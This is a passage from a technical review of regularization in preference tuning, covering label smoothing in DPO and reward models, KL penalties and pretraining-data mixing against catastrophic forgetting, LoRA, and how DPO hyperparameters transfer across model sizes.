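Most datasets label each pair only once, so the effect of a wrong label depends on how the model generalizes. A model that treats similar pairs alike averages the wrong label with the correct ones around it, but one that memorizes each pair learns the wrong preference.

The main reason to expect smoothing to become more valuable with size is that a larger model can memorize more. It also reaches large margins more easily, so the cap affects more pairs. But a larger model may also learn more of what similar pairs have in common, and a single pass through the data gives it little chance to memorize exceptions. In that case smoothing would lose value with size, because the model would be robust to the noise without it.

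A direct test would flip a known share of labels, train several sizes from one family and tune ε separately at each size. Chowdhury and colleagues did part of this when they trained GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, without adding noise, and measured how much each method improved the win rate over the starting policy.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2, 7 billion |
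|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Label smoothing (conservative DPO) reduced DPO's gain by 17% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger, while the robust correction increased it by 10% and 12%. The differences between model sizes are too small to show a trend, especially since the judge also changed, from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4. The researchers chose ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO on the smaller model, so a different rate might have suited conservative DPO better.

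Their theory doesn't predict a trend either. For a simplified policy in which only the last layer learns, they prove that the error of robust DPO is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), where d is the number of trained parameters, n is the number of comparisons, and ε is the fraction of labels flipped. Flipping 10% of the labels raises this bound by 25% regardless of d, and making up for that would take about 1.6 times as many comparisons. The result is only an upper bound, and it doesn't account for the memorization a full network can do.

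Some evidence suggests that size alone doesn't protect a model from bad labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) reviews earlier results on the hardest chat category of RewardBench, where guessing scores 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on either of two popular datasets scored below 55%, which earlier researchers attributed to noise in the labels. Models with 70 billion parameters trained on any of three older datasets did not exceed 60%, while one trained on the more carefully collected HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets differ in more than their error rates, but a tenfold increase in model size evidently did not make up for the weaknesses of the older ones.

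The HelpSteer2 team cleaned the labels instead of smoothing them. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the team kept the three most similar judgments on each. It then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or showed no overall preference. This raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Cleaner data leaves less for smoothing to correct at any model size.

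### A smoothing rate for each comparison

The best ε may depend more on the labels than on the model. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat the choice as a trade-off. A single label is a noisy estimate of how people in general would judge the pair. Smoothing makes the resulting gradient less noisy but biases it towards indifference. If a share q of people prefer the first response, the squared error in the gradient is smallest at

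ε = 2q(1 − q)

This gives a smoothing rate of 0 when everyone agrees, 0.18 when nine in ten people agree, and 0.48 when six in ten agree. If error is instead measured only by whether the gradient is exactly right, the best rate is the share of people in the minority.

Developers rarely know q, so Huang, Sharma and Mao estimate it during training. Their method groups comparisons by the model's confidence in its prediction, then sets each group's smoothing rate to the fraction of predictions in that group that disagree with the labels. A larger model that predicts preferences better would automatically receive less smoothing.

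This method could fail over several passes through the data. On the first pass, the model predicts each pair's label before training on that pair, so a disagreement with the label is informative. On later passes, a model that has memorized wrong labels would agree with them, so the method would reduce smoothing where it is most needed.

Huang, Sharma and Mao compared their method with DPO at a constant smoothing rate, using Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and StarChat2 (15 billion). They described their method's performance as competitive. The models come from different families, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

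### Smaller models can have less overconfidence to correct

The most explicit finding on label smoothing and model size comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that fine-tuning on instructions made models overconfident, and that smoothing corrected much of this with little change in accuracy. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.

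In this setting the model predicts the next token, and smoothing spreads a probability of ε over the whole vocabulary. In Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same data, smoothing improved calibration more as model size increased, with a clear gain at 8 billion parameters, a much smaller one at 3 billion and the smallest at 1 billion.

Huang, Lu and Zeng explain the pattern by a limit on how confident a small model can be. A language model summarizes the text so far in a hidden vector of D numbers, then multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Let ρ be the most that the matrix can stretch a vector, times the largest entry that the hidden vector can have. The vector of scores then has a length of at most ρ√D. Within that length, the most confident prediction gives one token a high score and all the others the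 same low score. The probability of the favoured token is therefore at most

1 / ( 1 + (V − 1) × exp( −ρ√( D × V/(V − 1) ) ) )

The result is a lower limit on entropy, but it rests on the same arrangement of scores. The smallest of the three models has a hidden size D of 2,048 and the largest has 4,096, and both have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. With a hypothetical ρ of 0.25, the highest possible probability is 39% for the smallest model and 98.6% for the largest. Doubling the smallest model's vocabulary would lower its maximum to 24%. Smoothing cannot improve the calibration of a model that is already underconfident.

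Whether the limit matters in practice depends on ρ, which training can change. Results for three other models show that overconfidence also depends on factors other than size. The figures below are calibration errors (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) after fine-tuning on the same instruction data. MMLU is in English, and GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages. The GlobalMMLU figures come from *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

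| Model | MMLU, no smoothing | MMLU, ε = 0.1 | GlobalMMLU, no smoothing | GlobalMMLU, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.341 | 0.020 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3 family, 8 billion | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

The smallest model gained by far the most, despite a hidden size of only 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,000. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to Gemma 2's softcapping, which squashes the scores into a fixed range. That is puzzling, because squashing alone should make a model less confident, although the model could learn larger scores to compensate. A simpler explanation is that smoothing helps in proportion to how overconfident a model is, and that size predicts this only within a model family.

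The limit probably doesn't carry over to preference training. A reward model with a single score compares two responses, so its probability isn't spread over a large vocabulary. With V = 2 and the same invented ρ, even the smallest model can be more than 99.9999% confident under the formula. In DPO, the margin adds up over the tokens of both responses. If a pair has 200 tokens in total, a small model can reach the 22-nat cap by shifting each token's log-probability by 0.11 nats in the right direction. Small reward models and DPO policies can therefore become overconfident enough for smoothing to matter.

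### Smoothing in generative reward models

A generative reward model reads a prompt and two responses, then outputs the token A or B to indicate the better one. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained such models from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to generate pairs of responses, using no preference labels, and then to predict the labels with a smoothing rate of 0.1. They derived the same loss as above, with the difference between the scores for A and B as the margin.

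The researchers describe smoothing as critical. In their ablation with the 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.1% to 83.6%, and accuracy on test pairs from the training distribution from 68.4% to 70.6%. Without the first stage of training, the same smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 78.8% to 80.2%. These gains are useful but smaller than the 3.9 points the model lost when the researchers removed the first stage. A standard form of smoothing raised the full model's RewardBench accuracy only to 82.5%.

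A smoothing rate of 0.01 gave the highest accuracy on pairs like those in the training data (71.9%), while 0.1 gave the highest on RewardBench (85.1%). Higher rates reduced accuracy on both. The 85.1% matches the score of the 8-billion-parameter GRAM model, and the researchers do not tabulate a score for that model without smoothing. The ablation therefore shows that smoothing can help a generative reward model, but not whether it helps a larger one more.

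A benchmark of fixed pairs may also understate the benefit of smoothing. Standard smoothing improved the RewardBench accuracy of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter generative reward model by only 0.7 points. But when Wang, Gan and colleagues trained policies against the reward model with PPO, the AlpacaEval win rate was 8.8% with smoothing and 6.8% without. With the full GRAM model, it was 12.6%.

### Protecting the hidden states of a reward model

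A reward model's scores depend on hidden states shaped by pretraining, and training on a limited set of comparisons can distort those states. In 2024, Yang and colleagues proposed continuing to train the model to generate text while it learns to score. The text-generation loss uses the same hidden states, so it discourages changes that would destroy what the model learned about language in pretraining. Freezing some parameters is a cruder way to preserve that learning.

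Wang, Gan and colleagues tested these methods and standard smoothing at both sizes on the same preference data. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same kind of reward model without the regularizer. HHH-Alignment is a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Regularizer and type of reward model | RewardBench, 3 billion | RewardBench, 8 billion | HHH-Alignment, 3 billion | HHH-Alignment, 8 billion |
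|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generation loss, single score | −1.6 | +3.3 | −3.7 | +3.7 |
| Freezing, single score | −2.3 | +0.8 | −8.6 | +1.5 |
| Freezing, generative | −2.0 | +2.6 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Standard smoothing, generative | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.9 | −0.8 |

The text-generation loss helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one on both tests. It did the same on pairs from the training distribution, adding 3.4 points at 8 billion parameters and subtracting 2.7 at 3 billion. Freezing also had a more favourable effect on the larger model. These results fit the idea that a small model needs most of its capacity to learn the preferences, while a larger one has room to keep its earlier abilities. Smoothing shows no such pattern, since its gain was larger at 8 billion parameters on one test and at 3 billion on the other.

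Two sizes are a weak basis for a trend, and the models come from different Llama releases. The researchers suspect they were wrong to freeze the smaller generative model's token embeddings, which make up a larger share of a small model's parameters. A weaker text-generation loss might also have suited the smaller model, so the table may reflect a difference in the best strength of the loss rather than in its benefit.

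### Margins and ensembles

Some datasets record how strongly a judge preferred the chosen response. Llama 2's developers used this information in a margin loss, −log σ(m − k), where m is the score margin and k is larger for stronger preferences. A margin loss has the opposite effect to smoothing. At a score margin of 2.2, the gradient of the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 is about zero, while the gradient of a margin loss with k = 3 is still at 69% of its maximum. A margin loss can make a reward model more sensitive to differences in quality, but it may also make the model learn wrong labels more firmly.

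Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the margin loss with the ordinary loss and with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. They trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on 6,766 pairs. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5% and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When the models were first trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss scored 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%. Weighting clear preferences more heavily therefore worked better than demanding a larger gap. The team tested only one model size, so the comparison provides no evidence about scaling.

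An ensemble addresses errors that remain in the reward model after training. Developers train several reward models, for example on different samples of the data, and reward the policy by their average or lowest score. A response that exploits a flaw in one model receives little reward unless the others share the flaw. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) applies a similar idea to training without reinforcement learning. The policy learns to reproduce the score differences of an explicit reward model, and a pessimistic version uses a family of plausible reward models to guard against errors in any one of them. This is equivalent to adding a KL term to the loss. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data.

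It is unclear how the benefit of an ensemble changes with model size. Larger reward models may make fewer errors, but models that start from the same pretrained network may make the same ones, and an ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. Five reward models take about five times as much compute to run as one, so an ensemble has to do better than a single larger reward model that uses the same total compute. Gao and colleagues' results imply that this larger model would be more robust than a smaller one.

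## Regularizers as protection against forgetting

Label smoothing and ensembles protect training from errors in the labels or the reward. Staying near a reference model is also meant to preserve abilities that the preference data don't cover, which would matter even if the labels and reward were perfect. If every training prompt asks for advice or a summary, each update still changes parameters that translation uses, but the reward doesn't fall when the policy gets worse at translation. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

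The KL penalty protects such abilities only indirectly, because developers compute it on the training prompts, which include no translation tasks. It works only if keeping the policy's behavior similar on those prompts also keeps it similar elsewhere. Most of the evidence on whether this holds, and on how model size affects it, comes from supervised fine-tuning.

### Early evidence from preference tuning

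*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared benchmark scores before and after preference tuning in models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Tuning severely lowered the smaller models' scores on standard language tests. At 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, it raised scores when the prompt contained no worked examples and left them about the same when it contained a few. By this measure, the large models had little forgetting for a regularizer to prevent, though their reward models were also larger.

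OpenAI's InstructGPT project, from the same year, ran into losses on reading-comprehension and translation tests. Its models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The developers responded by mixing pretraining data into training. As Lambert describes it, they added this term to the objective:

γ × average of log π(x) over pretraining text

The pretraining term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. With γ set to 27.8, it reduced the losses and lowered the reward only slightly. Raising the KL strength β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and SQuAD. A stronger KL penalty limits the changes developers want on the training prompts, while the pretraining term acts on other text.

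### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) nevertheless found in *RL's Razor* that drift on the new task can predict forgetting elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried many settings of supervised fine-tuning and of GRPO without a KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

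KL divergence accounted for most of this difference. A quadratic curve in the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image classifier, where the researchers could run far more tests, it explained 96%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%.

Their measure averages log(ref/π) over the reference model's responses, whereas the usual penalty averages log(π/ref) over the policy's. Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often, and the trained policy writes the first one 99% of the time. The penalty's divergence is then 0.64 nats, and theirs is 1.61. As the second response becomes rarer, the penalty's divergence never exceeds 0.69 but theirs grows without limit, so theirs is more sensitive to lost behaviour. In the classifier, though, the penalty's divergence still explained 93% of the variation.

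Reinforcement learning drifts less because it trains on the policy's own responses, which is called on-policy training. With a pass-or-fail reward, the nearest policy that always passes is the reference model restricted to its passing responses. If a share s of the reference model's responses pass, this policy's KL divergence from the reference model is −log s. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that on-policy training converges to this policy under conditions that neural networks don't fully meet.

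Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to match another writer's correct answers, which may be very different from its own. When the researchers gave the classifier the correct labels closest to its existing predictions, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

The preference loss SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry questions. DPO also trains on recorded responses, so it may need more protection against forgetting than PPO or GRPO. However, the experiment did not include DPO, and SimPO lacks DPO's reference model.

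The expression −log s also suggests that drift depends on scale. A reference model that passes 10% of the time has to move at least 2.3 nats to pass every time, while one that passes 50% of the time has to move at least 0.7. Larger models start with a higher success rate, so on-policy training should make them drift less. Shenfeld and colleagues compared sizes only for supervised fine-tuning, using the chemistry questions and models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but models of every size lost a substantial part of these abilities when trained to high accuracy on the new task. This comparison measured the trade-off between learning and forgetting, not how closely forgetting tracks KL divergence, and the researchers say it is unknown how that link behaves at frontier scale.

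### What a lower learning rate can do

Some of the forgetting in these comparisons may come from the choice of training settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) point out in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that researchers often choose the settings that score best on the new task without checking what the model has lost. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on a tool-use task. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1 point lower on that task than with the most aggressive settings, but 9.3 points higher on older abilities.

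On chemistry questions from the same source that Shenfeld and colleagues used, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4 on older abilities, while an on-policy method gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar-exam questions, the on-policy method still did better on both measures, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. The main findings were the same at 14 billion parameters, so catastrophic forgetting still occurred, but well-chosen settings could avoid most of it.

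These results weaken the claim that training has to be on-policy to preserve old abilities. They are still consistent with the link to KL divergence, since a low learning rate may work by keeping the divergence small. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the size of the parameter changes nor the training loss distinguished the harmful runs from the harmless ones.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer a mechanism based on four models of about 1 billion parameters. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on general benchmarks. Doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the change in the model's internal features but less than doubled the improvement in the loss. Training with larger steps therefore changes the features more by the time it reaches a given loss, and in this sense a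 low learning rate acts as a regularizer.

### Parameters and pretraining tokens

Whether larger models forget less depends partly on how much text they saw in pretraining. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, kept that amount at roughly 100 tokens per parameter and varied the model from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned on 12 kinds of text with 0.3 to 30 million tokens of each, and made pretraining data up to 5% of the mixture. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text. For scientific papers from arXiv, their fitted law is

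rise in loss = 1523 × D^0.30 / [ (1 + 544p) × N ]^0.74 + 0.06

Here D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the share of pretraining data in the mixture. Forgetting grows with D and falls with N. The constant 0.06 remains because fine-tuning starts at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with, which undoes some of the final improvement.

With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the law gives the following rises in loss:

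| Share of pretraining data | 41 million parameters | 1.27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Benefit of the 1% | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The benefit of mixing in pretraining data shrinks about thirteenfold as the model grows about thirtyfold. Mixing still removes the same 75% of avoidable forgetting, because p and N enter the law only as a product. For models larger than those used to fit it, the law's predictions were off by an average of 0.83% of the total loss. At a loss of around 2.5, that is about 0.02, or half the benefit at the largest size.

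In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of parameter count and pretraining tokens, mostly using models of up to 46 million parameters. Among models pretrained to the same loss, larger ones forgot less. In models with 6 million parameters, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. They explain both results by spare capacity. A network can store only a few bits per parameter, so more parameters leave more room for new information, while more pretraining tokens fill that room.

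A KL penalty helps a model learn without forgetting only while the model has spare capacity. When Marek and colleagues penalized changes in the model's predictions on pretraining text, models with spare capacity learned Spanish with little loss of English. Heavily pretrained models also forgot less under a strong penalty, but they failed to learn Spanish to the required standard.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, saw a similar effect in released models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was 2 to 3 points worse on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. They did not see this reversal in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to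 3 trillion tokens.

Tokens per parameter could explain the difference between these sizes. The harm appeared in the smaller model beyond about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger one was trained on only about 430. If that ratio alone determined when the harm begins, it would begin in a 7-billion-parameter model at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

Capacity may be only part of the explanation. Rofin and colleagues attribute the harm to gradually lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model more sensitive to small changes in its parameters. But Springer and colleagues also pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time, lowering the rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining still made the models more fragile, so its length seems to matter apart from the learning rate. In their simplified mathematical model, regularization towards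 the pretrained parameters postpones the harm but reduces learning of the new task.

Small released models can therefore be a poor guide to large ones. Marek and colleagues note that some models were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, whereas a trillion-parameter model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens would have been trained on 30 per parameter. If spare capacity determines how much a model forgets, the small model needs more protection, and a developer who tests regularizers on it will overestimate their benefit for the large one.

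### Larger models that forgot more

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite trend. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, with 1,000 examples per task. They tested a KL penalty computed on the fine-tuning examples, and also mixed in ordinary web text as a substitute for the unavailable pretraining data. The table shows how many points the average score on six general benchmarks dropped. The last column shows the average improvement on the new tasks, measured by similarity to the correct answers.

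| Regularizer | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | New-task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 2.5 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Web text, one passage per example | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 2.4 |
| Web text and β = 0.001 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

Without a regularizer, the 14-billion-parameter model ended slightly below the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. The protection from a penalty of β = 0.01 grew from 7.5 points at the smallest size to 18.9 at the largest. Using too weak a penalty, β = 0.001 instead of 0.01, also did more harm in larger models, lowering general ability by 3.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 9.9 at 14 billion. These values of β weight the divergence against a next-token loss, so they are not comparable with the published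 values for reinforcement learning.

The learning rate is a more likely cause of this trend than spare capacity. Riemer and colleagues chose the rate in trial runs at 3 billion parameters and kept it for every size, so it may have been too high for the larger models. In that case, the penalty was partly correcting a poor setting. Spare capacity doesn't explain the trend because, if all four models saw similar amounts of text in pretraining, the largest had the fewest tokens per parameter and should have forgotten the least.

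The benchmarks may also contribute. Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting on tests that required a written answer, such as programming, and much less on multiple-choice tests. A model trained to write headlines may have learned to answer briefly without losing much knowledge. Larger models have more points to lose on such tests because they start with higher scores, but in Riemer and colleagues' experiment the drop also grew as a share of the initial score, from 19% to 31%.

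*CapTrack* (2026), a broader evaluation of forgetting after post-training, found no consistent relationship between forgetting and model size when it pooled models from several families. Whether larger or smaller models forgot more varied with the ability and the training method. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more.

### KL penalties, pretraining data and low-rank adapters

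Developers can use a KL penalty alongside mixed-in pretraining data, as in the last row of the table above, or merge the two by computing the penalty on pretraining text instead of the new task's prompts. Marek and colleagues tested the merged method on a 205-million-parameter model that they fine-tuned on mathematical text. It caused the least forgetting of the methods they compared, though ordinary next-token training on the same pretraining text caused only slightly more.

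The two methods differed much more in a test on Llama 3.2, a 1-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data are not public. The researchers fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and used another model's pretraining data as a substitute. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, while next-token training on the substitute made forgetting worse than using no regularizer. Next-token training makes the model learn the substitute text, whereas the penalty only discourages changes to its predictions on that text. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, next-token training on substitute web text cut forgetting by about two-thirds on average.

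Developers without suitable data can have the model generate it. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama with only the marker that begins a text, and the KL penalty worked as well with the output as with the substitute data. Riemer and colleagues also tried generated text but could not make it varied enough to help much.

If low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits forgetting, it does so by restricting which changes training can make to the weights. It freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to some of the weight matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The low rank doesn't limit the size of the change, so the update can still alter the model's behaviour a great deal.

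In 2023, LoRA looked like a possible replacement for the KL penalty. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used PPO with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, training only about 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains. Against an older OpenAI model, the policy's win rate was 48.2% without a KL penalty, compared with 46.7% and 47.5% with two versions of the penalty. A Jensen-Shannon penalty did slightly better, at 49.8%. PPO also made the model's answers less factual, but LoRA largely avoided this. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA was itself a strong regularizer, but they lacked the hardware to test this by training all the parameters without a penalty.

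Later results from supervised fine-tuning are evidence against relying on LoRA alone to prevent forgetting. All the forgetting in Riemer and colleagues' table occurred with LoRA, even though the adapters made up less than 0.5% of each model's parameters. Marek and colleagues' 205-million-parameter model learned less of the new material and forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

*A Deafening Silence* (2026) suggests that LoRA's protection depends partly on which layers stay frozen. When a token is rare in the new data, training keeps pushing its probability down, and Adam turns the tiny gradients into full-sized updates to the token's row in the output layer. In the paper's experiments, forgetting was concentrated in these rows, and LoRA caused 23 times as much forgetting when the output layer was trainable as when it was frozen. A small change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68%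 of forgetting in the stable runs from a set of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

Unlike the supervised experiments, Sun and colleagues' PPO run was on-policy and lasted only 100 steps. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that a policy trained this way would forget little even without LoRA or a penalty. To find out whether either one reduces forgetting in such a run, researchers would have to train the same policy with and without each and measure its older abilities as well as its win rate.

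## Whether small-scale comparisons predict results at larger scale

Few of the experiments in the earlier sections used models above 14 billion parameters. A developer training a much larger model might want to reuse a setting (such as β = 0.05), a ranking (such as DPO above SimPO), or the shape of a curve (such as the gold reward rising and then falling as KL divergence increases). Any of these can transfer to the larger model without the others. For example, a KL penalty could beat no penalty at every model size even if its best strength fell tenfold as models grew, and the gold reward could follow the same law at every size with different coefficients.

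### DPO settings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Mahadik and colleagues tested whether the best DPO setting for one model works for another. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same instructions, then trained each on about 259,000 comparisons from Dolci, an open dataset. For every size, they tried every combination of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus some extra settings. They scored the resulting models on four chat benchmarks, where a language model judges the responses, and on seven fixed tests.

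They ranked the nine shared settings at each size and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order at both sizes and −1 means the reverse. On the chat benchmarks, the correlation was 0.70 between the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and 0.48 to 0.82 among the three larger ones. Every correlation between one of the two small models and one of the three larger ones was negative, from −0.13 to −0.72, so settings that did well on the small models tended to do badly on the larger ones.

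The worst transfer failure was between neighbouring sizes. Among the nine shared settings, a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01 had the best average over all 11 benchmarks at both 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. At 4 billion, its regret was 0.997, practically the worst of the nine. At 8 billion, its regret was only 0.29, so the distance between two sizes doesn't predict how badly a setting will transfer.

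The learning rate caused this failure, not β. The best shared setting at 4 billion parameters also had β = 0.01, but half the learning rate. With the extra settings included, the best learning rate fell by a factor of 20, from 8 × 10⁻⁶ at 1.7 billion parameters to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 14 billion, while β = 0.01 was best at every size. This is plausible because such a small β may barely restrain a DPO run.

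The best β could still change with model size, because the winning value, 0.01, was the lowest in the grid. If the true best value fell from 0.008 at the smallest size to 0.001 at the largest, 0.01 would still score best at both. The choice also depended on the benchmarks. On chat alone, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did best with β = 0.02.

Noise could explain part of the reversal. Each setting had a single training run, and the two language models that judged the chat responses disagreed about the smallest model. Their rankings of the nine settings had a correlation of −0.27 at 0.6 billion parameters but at least 0.90 at every larger size, so disagreement between judges can't explain why the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ranking reversed. The choice of setting matters because the best and worst settings at 4 billion parameters differ by 295 Elo points, which is more than DPO's whole gain.

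### The same models with different preference data

Mahadik and colleagues repeated the shared grid with 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The table gives the best of the nine settings on each dataset, with scores averaged over all benchmarks. The last column shows the regret from using the Dolci winner on UltraFeedback.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Dolci: learning rate, β | UltraFeedback: learning rate, β | Regret |
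|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 |

For the two largest models, the best learning rate on one dataset was the worst on the other. A developer who tested only the smallest model would have seen no difference between the datasets. Training length may be part of the cause. One pass took about 470 updates on UltraFeedback and about 2,030 on Dolci, so the shorter UltraFeedback runs may have needed a higher learning rate to make as much progress. For both models, the best learning rate on UltraFeedback was the highest tested, so the true best values could be higher still.

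In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight preference losses separately on each model. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, the same data used for the Qwen3 models, their best DPO setting was a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.01. That setting did worst for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. The results are hard to compare directly because the models, benchmarks and search grids all differ. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ was the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried and the lowest in the shared Qwen3 grid.

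Their results also show more clearly how the best β changes with model size, because they tried values down to 0.001. For DPO on chat data, the best β fell from 0.01 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.003 for an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, it fell from 0.1 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to 0.05 for a 14-billion-parameter one. IPO's best β stayed at 0.001 on chat and fell from 0.05 to 0.005 on mathematics. Like the Pythia experiments, these results suggest that larger models trained with DPO work best with a weaker penalty. But the task mattered more than the size. The best β for DPO was more than 30 times as high for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as for the 8-billion-parameter chat model.

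### Why small models can be harder to tune

In pretraining, the choice of hyperparameters matters less as models grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 4 to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. At those rates, a researcher needs to try about 36 random settings at 4 million parameters for a 95% chance of finding one that good, and about 9 at 134 million.

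This sensitivity can hide a regular trend. When Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to the best of 4 or 16 settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the performance of larger models. Some reported failures to predict large experiments from small ones may therefore come from tuning the small models too little.

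Their result is compatible with the DPO study. Their largest model was smaller than the smallest Qwen3 model, and part of the drop in sensitivity came from increasing the training data along with the parameters. Preference tuning also starts from a capable model, so a bad setting can destroy abilities that a newly initialized network doesn't have.

Pretraining loss is also a reliable measure of success that is easy to compute. With the training data fixed, models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so researchers can compare settings by loss alone. DPO has no equivalent measure. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, the average regret over all benchmarks was 0.53.

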